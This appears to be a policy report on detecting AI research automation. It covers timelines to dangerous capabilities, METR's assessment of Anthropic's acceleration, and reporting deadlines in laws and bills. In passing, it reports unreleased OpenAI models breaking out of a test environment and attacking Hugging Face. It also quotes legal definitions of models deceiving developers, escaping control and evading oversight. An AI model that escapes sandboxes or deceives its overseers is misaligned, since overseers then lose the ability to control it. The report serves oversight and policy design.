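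Even for the 49% figure, Tadepalli models only the computing power that runs automated researchers. A shortage of computing power for experiments or training could make self-sustaining acceleration less likely than his simulations suggest.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave median dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The earliest date comes from simulations in which AI was already speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. The latest comes from extending the trend in how much staff say AI speeds up their work. These dates are about three and 20 months after November 2026.

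Individual forecasts also differ widely. In the podcast episode *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked two researchers about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that would make AI more competent than any human expert. Ege Erdil put it at about 20%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put it above 50%.

IFP raises the possibility that full automation would only continue the current trend. In that case, AI might still reach dangerous capabilities, but research automation would not be a special warning sign of them.

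### A worked example

A simple model shows how these disagreements affect the time to danger. It needs three numbers:

- *D*, the distance to the dangerous capability, in years of progress at the old rate;
- *s*, the acceleration factor when the clock starts;
- *τ*, the time in years that the acceleration factor takes to double.

If the acceleration factor keeps doubling at regular intervals, the amount of progress after *t* years is:

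**progress = (s × τ ÷ ln 2) × (2^(t/τ) − 1)**

Here ln 2 is about 0.693. Setting the progress equal to *D* and solving for *t* gives:

**time to danger = τ × log₂(1 + D × ln 2 ÷ (s × τ))**

Suppose the dangerous capability is four years away at the old rate, progress is already twice as fast, and its speed doubles every six months. Then *D* = 4, *s* = 2 and *τ* = 0.5, and the time to danger is 0.96 years, or about 50 weeks. If progress stayed at twice the old rate, the time to danger would be two years.

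Suppose we start counting only when progress reaches four times the old rate. That happens six months later, when AI has already made 1.4 of the four years of progress. The rest will take 0.46 years, or about 24 weeks.

This model is less extreme than Cotra's extrapolation. Progress accelerates without becoming infinite, because each doubling of speed takes the same time instead of half as long as the last. The next table varies the three numbers.

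| Distance at the old rate | Speed at the start | Speed doubles every | Time to danger | Time at constant speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 2 times | 6 months | 11½ months | 2 years |
| 2 years | 2 times | 6 months | 7½ months | 1 year |
| 8 years | 2 times | 6 months | 16 months | 4 years |
| 4 years | 1.3 times | 6 months | 14 months | 3.1 years |
| 4 years | 3 times | 6 months | 9 months | 1.3 years |
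| 4 years | 2 times | 12 months | 15 months | 2 years |
| 2 years | 3 times | 3 months | 4½ months | 8 months |
| 8 years | 1.7 times | 24 months | 33 months | 4.7 years |

Doubling the distance from four years to eight adds only about five months, because progress is fastest towards the end. Disagreement about the present speed also has a modest effect. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not be surprised if Anthropic's true acceleration were anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, which gives a time to danger of nine to 14 months if the other numbers stay the same.

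A limit on speed delays distant dangers much more than near ones. Suppose a shortage of computing power keeps progress to at most four times the old rate, which is a stricter limit than Davidson has in mind. A capability that was four years away at the old rate would then take about 14 months to reach instead of 11½. One that was 20 years away would take about five years instead of two. Limits on computing power could therefore delay superintelligence for years without giving much more warning of the first dangerous capabilities.

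### Why nuclear estimates are more stable

Chemistry and metalworking determine how long it takes to turn plutonium into weapon parts, and neither has changed much. Experts can also check the IAEA's estimates against experience, as Cochran did with the Hiroshima bomb.

The time AI would take to reach dangerous capabilities shrinks as automation advances. In the worked example, measuring from six months later halves the time available. By contrast, a state that diverts its plutonium six months later still has to do the same work to turn it into a weapon.

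Estimates of the time to danger are also changing quickly. Earlier in 2026, Todd reported Greenblatt's estimate that AI made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, enough to make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. The default AI Futures model then gave about two years until progress took off. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues all thought one would probably arrive in 2027. Even the most aggressive version of their earlier model had put the chance of the acceleration they inferred from METR's report below 4%.

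This change comes partly from real progress and partly from correcting an error in the model. The next correction could go in the opposite direction, particularly if Tadepalli is right that computing power explains much of Anthropic's acceleration.

The range of estimates is also much wider than any the IAEA uses. The IAEA's widest range is 3–12 months, for low-enriched and natural uranium, a fourfold difference. In the worked example, the longest time is more than seven times the shortest, and the dangerous acceleration might never happen.

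### Should planners assume the worst?

The IAEA assumes that a state has prepared everything except the nuclear material. Planners have good reason to be similarly pessimistic about AI, because if they assume too much time, the warning could come too late to be useful, whereas assuming too little may mean spending money on monitoring and preparations before they are needed.

But the IAEA's pessimistic assumptions are about preparations that a government can choose to make, so it is reasonable to assume that the government has made all of them. An AI company can prepare too, but it can't control how hard the next ideas will be to find, or whether the results of small experiments will hold for large models.

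Combining the worst value of every unknown could therefore produce a very unlikely scenario. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the dangerous capability is as close as two years away, and a one-in-ten chance that each of the other two numbers is as bad as the 4½-month case assumes. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them are that bad is one in 1,000. They may not be independent, since a strong feedback loop could affect both the current speed and how quickly it doubles, but the combined case would still be less likely than any one of its assumptions.

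Cotra's extrapolation would be even harder to use for planning. Its last steps take days and then hours, so a government that took it literally would have no time to respond once those steps began.

It would be more practical to use a pessimistic estimate for the whole calculation, such as the time by which dangerous capabilities have only a 10% chance of arriving. Forecasters would have to publish their full range of results, and planners would have to update the figure whenever new evidence appeared.

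Pessimism also does more harm when the response is drastic. IFP warns that slowing AI could delay new medicines and other benefits. Mowshowitz argues that a plan is inadequate if it would be too slow should the crucial events come in 2027, but also if it has no fallback in case they come later. Planners could therefore use the short estimate to decide how soon monitoring and emergency powers must be ready, but require stronger evidence before stopping any research.

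## How quickly has research automation been detected so far?

In the one well-documented case, detection took months. In November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The estimate came 113 days after the cut-off date for a group of models that, in METR's view, may already have crossed the company's threshold. The true delay is unknown because nobody knows when Anthropic crossed it. The company saw the evidence before the public did, but even insiders needed several new models to tell a lasting change from a single jump.

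### What happened at Anthropic

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | Anthropic's models begin to improve faster, according to METR's later estimate |
| February 2026 | Anthropic rates the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low |
| May 2026 | METR finds the evidence for that rating inadequate |
| 15 July 2026 | Cut-off date for Anthropic's next risk report |
| 12 August 2026 | METR begins an assessment at Anthropic |
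| 14 August 2026 | Anthropic reports that AI has made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| 29 October 2026 | METR finishes its work at the company |
| 2 November 2026 | Anthropic tells investors it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration |
| 5 November 2026 | METR publishes its assessment and a review of the August report |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic tells investors it has met the threshold |

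The first warning came in November 2025, when wunan, a user of the LessWrong forum, shared a comment that Anthropic had given very little evidence against an imminent acceleration. Its models scored close to the maximum on its tests of research ability, and the median heavy user of its AI reported that their productivity had doubled. Another user replied that they didn't believe the figure, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. The warning may have been right, but nobody could tell at the time whether it was a false alarm.

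Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covered Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models. METR agreed that the risk from these models was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, including its own tests. It thought Anthropic's staff survey provided little evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

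METR's more important objection was that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before AI could do all the research. If METR's later estimate is right, Anthropic's progress had already been faster for about four months when the February report appeared. Outsiders would have struggled to notice the change. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that the report relied heavily on private evidence, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

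In spring 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was much more capable than its predecessors. According to *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company considered whether AI had caused the jump, interviewed staff, and confidently credited human research for the gains it could identify. Anthropic staff also reported that the model made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called a true fourfold gain very unlikely, because AI would have to be as useful as having every employee do four hours of work in one.

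Anthropic had disclosed that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July, Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, used several economic models to estimate what this meant for research as a whole. All of them implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, provided the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagreed. Even if he was right, doubling researchers' output would not double the pace of AI progress, which also depends on computing power.

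Anthropic's August risk report covered 24 February to 15 July (Enterprise DNA, *Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic told the public that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version, which METR was allowed to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two.

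Using one of the leading indicators in the private report, METR calculated that progress was 1.97 times as fast as before. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure reliably, and a company that reports only which side of a threshold it is on can hide how close it is. Publishing the estimate and its range would have given an earlier warning, even if Anthropic had concluded that it was below the threshold.

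### How METR measured the speed-up

METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff to its 11-week assessment of Anthropic. The staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied data on training compute, staff numbers, AI use and test scores, including scores for unreleased models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), it did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems.

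The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so it can compare models that took different tests. Passing a hard test raises a model's score more than passing an easy one. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of tests, most of them internal.

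To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it. They then compare the slopes:

**slope ratio = points gained per year after the date ÷ points gained per year before it**

METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025. A ratio of 1 means scores are rising as fast as before, and a ratio of 2 means they are rising twice as fast. The table shows how METR's estimate depends on the method.

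| Method | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Alternative analyses of the scores | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement, based partly on private evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The confidence interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, not other choices such as which models to include and how to treat test difficulty. Brinsa reports that most alternatives fitted the data about equally well. So on test scores alone, Anthropic could have been well below or well above its threshold.

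METR had two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's scores for the earlier period may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later improvement. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller in METR's comparison.

The assessors also had to decide what had caused the speed-up, and were confident that it was not faster growth in training compute. They thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. This estimate was subjective, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher described testing many more ideas because AI saved a day or two of programming on each, while another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

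METR could not publish most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic had the right to redact private information. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help competitors speed up. METR could tell readers where a redaction affected its conclusions, but readers could not check the evidence.

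Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work.

These arrangements make the assessment more credible than a company's statement about itself. But the METR team was not unanimous, and the public evidence that there is a speed-up is stronger than the evidence for any particular estimate of its size. The evidence also comes mostly from well-specified tasks, and progress on these may not carry over to deciding which experiments are worth doing.

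### How long did detection take?

Detection time is measured from a starting date, which is uncertain in the Anthropic case. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The next table gives the delays that can be calculated from known dates.

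| Period | Length | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 to METR's publication | About 13 months | The delay in publishing an outside estimate of faster progress, whatever caused it |
| 15 July to Anthropic's August report | 30 days | The time the company took to publish its own assessment |
| 15 July to METR's publication | 113 days | The shortest possible delay before METR's public warning if Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July |
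| 15 July to Anthropic's statement of 10 November | 118 days | The same for the company's own declaration |
| August report to the statement of 10 November | 88 days | The time between "not yet" and "we have met this threshold" |

The estimate of 113 days depends on Anthropic having crossed the threshold on 15 July. The delay was 188 days if it crossed on 1 May and 65 days if it crossed on 1 September.

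October 2025 is probably too early to start counting. Anthropic's threshold requires AI to be a plausible cause of the doubling, and METR thinks other factors mattered more at first. The 13 months therefore measure how long it took to publish evidence of faster progress, and research automation may have become the main cause only partway through that period.

The assessment itself took most of the 113 days. METR started work 28 days after the cut-off date, spent 78 days at Anthropic and published seven days later. An evaluator already inside the company could have saved the first four weeks and perhaps some of the next 11, but not all of them, because newer unreleased models arrived during the year and made a lasting change look more likely than a one-off jump.

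Anthropic knew more than the public throughout, because its staff were already using models that outsiders had not seen. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that one internal model appeared to be more powerful than any Anthropic had released. The company did not plan to release it, so anyone who followed only public launches would have missed it.

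Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks that including internal models made a large difference. With only public models, he writes, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, without a lasting change in its rate. That argument fails once the internal models are included. An outside authority that relied on public releases would therefore have taken longer than METR to detect the change.

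Anthropic based its declaration of 10 November on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, so the declaration is not quite a detection either. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that a day earlier Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Both statements can be true, because one concerned a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. The declaration was an early warning if it came before progress had actually doubled, but if METR's central estimate is right, progress had already doubled by then.

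Cotra had concluded from METR's report four days earlier that Anthropic was already over the threshold. That four-day gap, and the five days between METR's report and the company's declaration, show that people can react within days once good evidence is public, but the delay before publication was much longer.

### Why a change of trend takes months to see

Each new model scores a little above or below the trend, so one good result is weak evidence that progress has sped up. To see how long it takes to be reasonably sure, suppose a company releases a model every two months, the scores scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points, and analysts know the old trend exactly. Progress then speeds up by 15 points a year, which slightly more than doubles the rate of 13.6 points a year that Anthropic measured up to Claude Opus 4.6.

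Fifteen points a year is only 2.5 points per release, not much more than the usual scatter. To find out whether the change is real, analysts fit a line to the new models' scores and measure how much steeper it is than the old trend. The standard error gives the typical size of the mistake in that measurement:

**standard error = scatter ÷ √(sum of squared distances of the release dates from their average)**

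Two releases two months apart are each one month, or 1/12 of a year, from their average date. The standard error is 2 ÷ √(2/144), or about 17 points a year, which is larger than the change. More releases over a longer period reduce the standard error. In the table, a detection means the measured increase is more than twice the standard error.

| Releases on the new trend | Time since the first | Standard error (points a year) | Increase needed (points a year) | Chance of detecting the change |
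|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | 17.0 | 33.9 | 13% |
| 3 | 4 months | 8.5 | 17.0 | 41% |
| 4 | 6 months | 5.4 | 10.7 | 79% |
| 5 | 8 months | 3.8 | 7.6 | 97% |

The true increase of 15 points exceeds twice the standard error only at the fourth release, six months after the first. Even then, random variation in the scores would hide the change about one time in five. The first release on the new trend could also come almost two months after progress sped up, so the total delay could be nearly eight months.

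Releasing models more often speeds up detection only slightly. With a new model every month, the increase would pass the test at the sixth release, five months after the first. This saves only one month, because less progress would separate each model from the next. Nuclear inspectors who visit a store twice as often halve the longest possible delay, since plutonium is either there or missing, but a trend can't be detected until enough change has accumulated.

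Better measurement helps more. If the scatter were 1 point instead of 2, analysts could detect the speed-up at the third release, four months after the first. A smaller speed-up takes longer to detect. If progress rose by 7.5 points a year instead of 15, analysts would need six releases over ten months.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above the old trend, equal to roughly five extra months of normal progress. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was less capable and scored only about one point above the trend, within the margin of error. Todd concluded that spring that it was too early to call the jump an acceleration, because only one model had shown it.

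The estimates rose as more models arrived. Mowshowitz lists a speed-up of at least 1.5 times from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, which was published about six weeks before his article. He then lists about 1.7 times from its documentation for a Haiku model and 1.9 times from METR's report. He adds that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15–1.3 times in 2026. Experts who expect little change will reasonably ask for more evidence before they accept a large one, which further delays detection.

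Real data are also harder to use than the data in the example. Analysts do not know the old trend exactly, and they usually choose the date of the change after looking at the scores. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

### Evidence from other companies

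Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and greater investment in its organisation.

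In an interview published a few weeks later, on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, gave a different impression. He called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). He may have been thinking of models that came after the October analysis, and an interview remark is much weaker evidence than a measured trend.

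Both statements could be true of the same period. If new ideas were becoming harder to find, AI's help might have kept progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed. An index of capabilities would then show no acceleration, although AI was doing much more of the research. A detection system that measured only the speed of progress would miss this automation. Missing it might not matter immediately, but could leave regulators unprepared if progress later sped up.

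Data that combine many companies point to an earlier change. Epoch AI dates the jump in its index to April 2024 and links it to reasoning models. It also found a similar but smaller acceleration, of about 40%, in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete, and dated it to October 2024. Two good measures therefore give dates six months apart for what may be the same change. Epoch AI's data for this analysis run to at least November 2025, 19 months after the earlier date.

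Epoch AI's finding is consistent with METR's. METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so most of it falls after the change that Epoch AI found, and METR was looking for a further acceleration.

In a separate analysis, Epoch AI checked whether such results depended on the method. It compared eight types of curve, from a straight line to faster kinds of growth, and selected the data in four ways. One of these guarded against more frequent releases making progress look faster than it is. Three of the four measures of capability showed an acceleration, and reasoning models were again the main reason.

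Combining companies' figures can also create an acceleration that no single company has experienced. In Todd's example, the total revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, and the total sped up largely because Anthropic's share of it grew. An authority that wanted to detect research automation would need data from each company as well as an industry average.

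OpenAI's data show the sharpest change. On 22 November 2026, the company published its record of pretraining loss, a measure of how well its models predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025.

If computing power grows at a steady rate, researchers would normally expect the loss to fall more and more slowly. For example, if each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the loss by 20%, the first increase lowers it from 1.00 to 0.80, a drop of 0.20, but the second lowers it only to 0.64, a drop of 0.16. A sudden steepening suggests that OpenAI found much better methods, used much more computing power, or both.

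Loss and capability are on different scales, so the sevenfold figure does not mean that OpenAI's models became more capable seven times as fast. The figure also does not measure how much of the improvement came from AI. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, so other companies cannot easily compare their results with OpenAI's.

OpenAI could have seen the change as it happened, but outsiders could not calculate it until the company chose to publish the record, at least eight months after the change began.

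## What deadlines do companies and governments already set?

Most existing deadlines give a company between 24 hours and 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. Other rules require regular reports, usually every three to six months. None of the main laws and bills sets a maximum time for detecting research automation, and none appears to base a time limit on how soon danger could follow. Early company policies came closest to such a rule by requiring more frequent tests when AI progressed faster.

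### Where the laws and bills stand

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed its final amendments in March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text is in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*.

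The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply, and the code contains most of the specific time limits.

The United States has no equivalent federal law. In December 2026, four proposals in Congress bear on research automation:

- **FRONTIER Act.** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as pending in House committees. Trahan has since released a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined.
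- **AI Incident Reporting Act.** Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House.
- **MONITOR Act.** Senator Adam Schiff put it forward around the beginning of December.
- **SAFE AI Act.** Three House members, including one Republican, released a discussion draft in the same week.

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

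The table compares the main time limits. The FRONTIER entries come from the July text.

| Rule | What starts the clock | Time limit | Who is told | Does internal use count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, incidents | The company discovers an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | California's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Yes |
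| SB 53, risk summaries | The calendar | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule the company chooses | Office of Emergency Services | Yes |
| RAISE Act, incidents | The company determines that an incident has happened, or has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours from discovery if lives are in imminent danger | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, or a suitable authority in the 24-hour case | Yes |
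| RAISE Act, risk summaries | The calendar | Every three months, or another schedule the office accepts | The same office | Yes |
| EU AI Act, notification | Training passes 10²⁵ operations, or the company learns that it will | Two weeks | European Commission | Mainly covers models for the EU market |
| EU code, incidents | The company learns that its model was involved | 2–15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office | Mainly covers models for the EU market |
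| FRONTIER bill, incidents | The company has facts that support a reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours from discovery if lives are in imminent danger | Commerce Department, or the police in the 24-hour case | Yes |
| FRONTIER bill, risk summaries | The calendar | Every three months, or another agreed schedule | Commerce Department | Yes |
| FRONTIER bill, auditor's reports | The auditor's judgement | At least every six months | Commerce Department and the company | Yes |
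| AI Incident Reporting bill | The company discovers an incident | Seven days | Commerce Department | No distinction reported |
| MONITOR bill | The company wants to release a model | Approval before release | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Approval concerns release |
| SAFE draft | The company wants to deploy a model | Testing before deployment | Government evaluators | Yes |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | The calendar | A risk report every three to six months | The public, with redactions | Yes |

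### What companies have to report

Research automation is not a reportable incident in California or New York. Both states define a "critical safety incident" as one of four things:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), and this leads to death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
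- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

"Catastrophic risk" is also defined narrowly, as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without human supervision, or escaping control. A company could hand all its research to AI without causing such an incident.

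The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, has a broader definition that includes stolen weights and loss of control even if nobody is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the LessWrong forum, interprets this to mean that a company would have 72 hours to report any model that broke out of its test environment.

In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI would probably have had to report the incident under the FRONTIER bill. Since nobody was reported hurt, California's definition would probably have covered it only if the models had deceived OpenAI in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely.

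Moran's bill is more relevant here because it specifically covers a model's ability to speed up AI research. PYMNTS, a business news site, reports that the bill also covers attempts to evade human oversight. After receiving a company's report, the Commerce Department would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious threats. Congress could learn of a threat nine days after the company discovered it, but the bill's time limit starts only at discovery.

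In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that companies disclose how they use AI to develop new models. DiMolfetta (2026) writes in *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* that this would give the government a closer look at AI's role in that work. Such disclosure would be useful even if no incident had occurred.

### Why a reporting deadline does not ensure early detection

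An authority has to wait for two things to happen:

**time until the authority knows = detection time + reporting time**

A reporting deadline limits only the time between discovering an incident and reporting it. Suppose the same kind of incident happens at two Californian companies on 1 March. The first monitors its models closely, discovers the incident on 3 March and reports it on 20 March. It has taken 17 days and broken the state's 15-day limit. The second has poor monitoring, discovers its incident on 1 September and reports it on 10 September. It has complied with the law, although the state learned of its incident almost six months later than the first company's.

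A company cannot delay New York's 72-hour deadline by refusing to decide whether an incident has happened, because the 72 hours also run from when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. But a company that never collects the relevant facts can still delay indefinitely.

A short reporting deadline would have made little difference in Anthropic's case. METR published its warning seven days after finishing its work at the company. If the end of that work counts as the moment of discovery, a 72-hour rule would have brought the warning forward by only four days.

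A detection deadline would start when the event happens, whether or not anyone notices. The EU's notification rule comes close to this. A company has two weeks to notify the Commission after the computing power used to train a model passes 10²⁵ operations, or after the company learns that this will happen. The two weeks run even if the company doesn't notice that it has passed the threshold.

That rule is practical because companies plan and measure how much computing power they use. If a regulator set a similar deadline for a doubling in the speed of AI progress, a company and the regulator might disagree by months about when the doubling happened.

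Governments could also limit the activity itself. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". A company would have to measure its progress to know whether it was complying. Exceeding the bound would break a rule, as diverting plutonium does.

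Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would go further. It would ban models that recursively improve themselves until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the work, according to *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026). Independent auditors inside each company would report directly to that agency. The ban would still need a definition of self-improvement, and the auditors would need time to detect a violation.

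### How often companies must report

Regular reports can limit the delay even when nobody has declared an incident. If a company measures research automation before each quarterly report, a change that becomes measurable just after one report should appear in the next, about three months later. If the change takes six months to become measurable, the total delay could reach nine months.

In both states, large developers must send a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models. Neither law sets how often they must do a new assessment or requires them to measure how much of their research AI does.

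In California, a company can replace the three-month schedule with another "reasonable" one by telling the state in writing. New York's office must approve any change, and the FRONTIER bill would require the Commerce Department's approval. Despite the identical three-month figure, a yearly report might therefore satisfy California's law if a court considered it reasonable.

The FRONTIER bill would also make the largest developers hire a licensed auditor. These are companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years. The auditor would have to report at least every six months, and would decide how often based partly on how the risks were evolving. If research began to accelerate, the auditor could switch to monthly reports without waiting for Congress to change the law.

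If new capabilities invalidated an earlier finding of adequate safety, the auditor would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department and the company. The company would then have seven days to propose a remedy, and the auditor another seven to judge it. Counting from the auditor's decision that the earlier finding no longer held, the department might receive the warning on day seven and the agreed response on day 28.

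The auditor would have to refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend a model's development or internal use, and the order would take effect as soon as the company received it. This process would be much faster than governments' response to Iran, which took years, but only if the auditor recognised the risk and the Secretary was willing to act.

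Setting up the system would take much longer. Under the July text, the department would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. The largest companies would have up to a year after the first suitable licence was issued to hire an auditor, whose first report might come six months later. That adds up to about two years, even if the department licensed an auditor as soon as its rules were ready.

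The SAFE draft has the same problem. It would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal or external deployment, but most of its measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the draft's biggest weakness. If the time to danger were about a year, as in the earlier worked example, the evaluators could arrive too late. The Commerce Secretary would, however, gain emergency powers to halt development almost immediately.

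The White House's SI Force, a task force on advanced AI, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors already familiar with a company could start work as soon as its progress sped up. But meeting the deadline would not guarantee that the auditors had enough access or knew what to measure.

Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, also called for independent monitors inside AI companies. His MONITOR Act would have independent organisations evaluate models and would require government approval before release. A rule tied to release could miss a model used only internally.

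### How company policies set their schedules

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, required new tests whenever a model's effective computing power, which includes gains from better algorithms, grew fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning while a dangerous model was still a sixfold increase away. Because this safety buffer was larger than the interval between tests, the company should have had time to notice the danger before reaching it.

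This resembles the IAEA's attempt to match inspections to conversion times, with growth in effective computing power taking the place of time. It also adjusts automatically when progress speeds up. If effective computing power grows ninefold in a normal year, the interval and buffer are:

| Speed of progress | Time between tests (fourfold growth) | Safety buffer (sixfold growth) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 7.6 months | 9.8 months |
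| Twice normal | 3.8 months | 4.9 months |
| Four times normal | 1.9 months | 2.4 months |

If a model passed the danger sign just after a test, then at normal speed the company would have about two months left when the next test detected it, but at twice the speed it would have only about one. Testing more often therefore doesn't by itself preserve the time available to respond, and the response may still take just as long. The policy also required tests every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

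Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, used a similar method. The company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning. It would set the warning level so that each test flagged a model that might become dangerous before the next test. In 2025 it extended its safety reviews to large internal deployments of models that could significantly advance AI research.

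OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires the company to evaluate each frontier model it plans to release. It also requires evaluation of any AI agent that substantially extends the state of the art, even if only OpenAI's staff will use it. That could provide an early test of research ability, but a series of small improvements might speed up research without any one of them being substantial enough to require an evaluation.

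Anthropic's 2026 policy relies more on the calendar, with a risk report every three to six months. A calendar schedule is easier for the public to check, but it becomes less protective as progress accelerates. If progress were four times as fast as normal, a six-month gap between reports would contain two years of progress at the normal rate.

### Is any limit based on the time to danger?

No current or proposed legal deadline appears to be based on an estimate of how quickly dangerous capabilities could emerge. In its findings for SB 53, California's legislature says that timely reports keep authorities "promptly informed" and help them respond when such capabilities emerge. It does not estimate how quickly that might happen or explain why companies should have 15 days to report. New York gives almost the same reason for its 72-hour limit.

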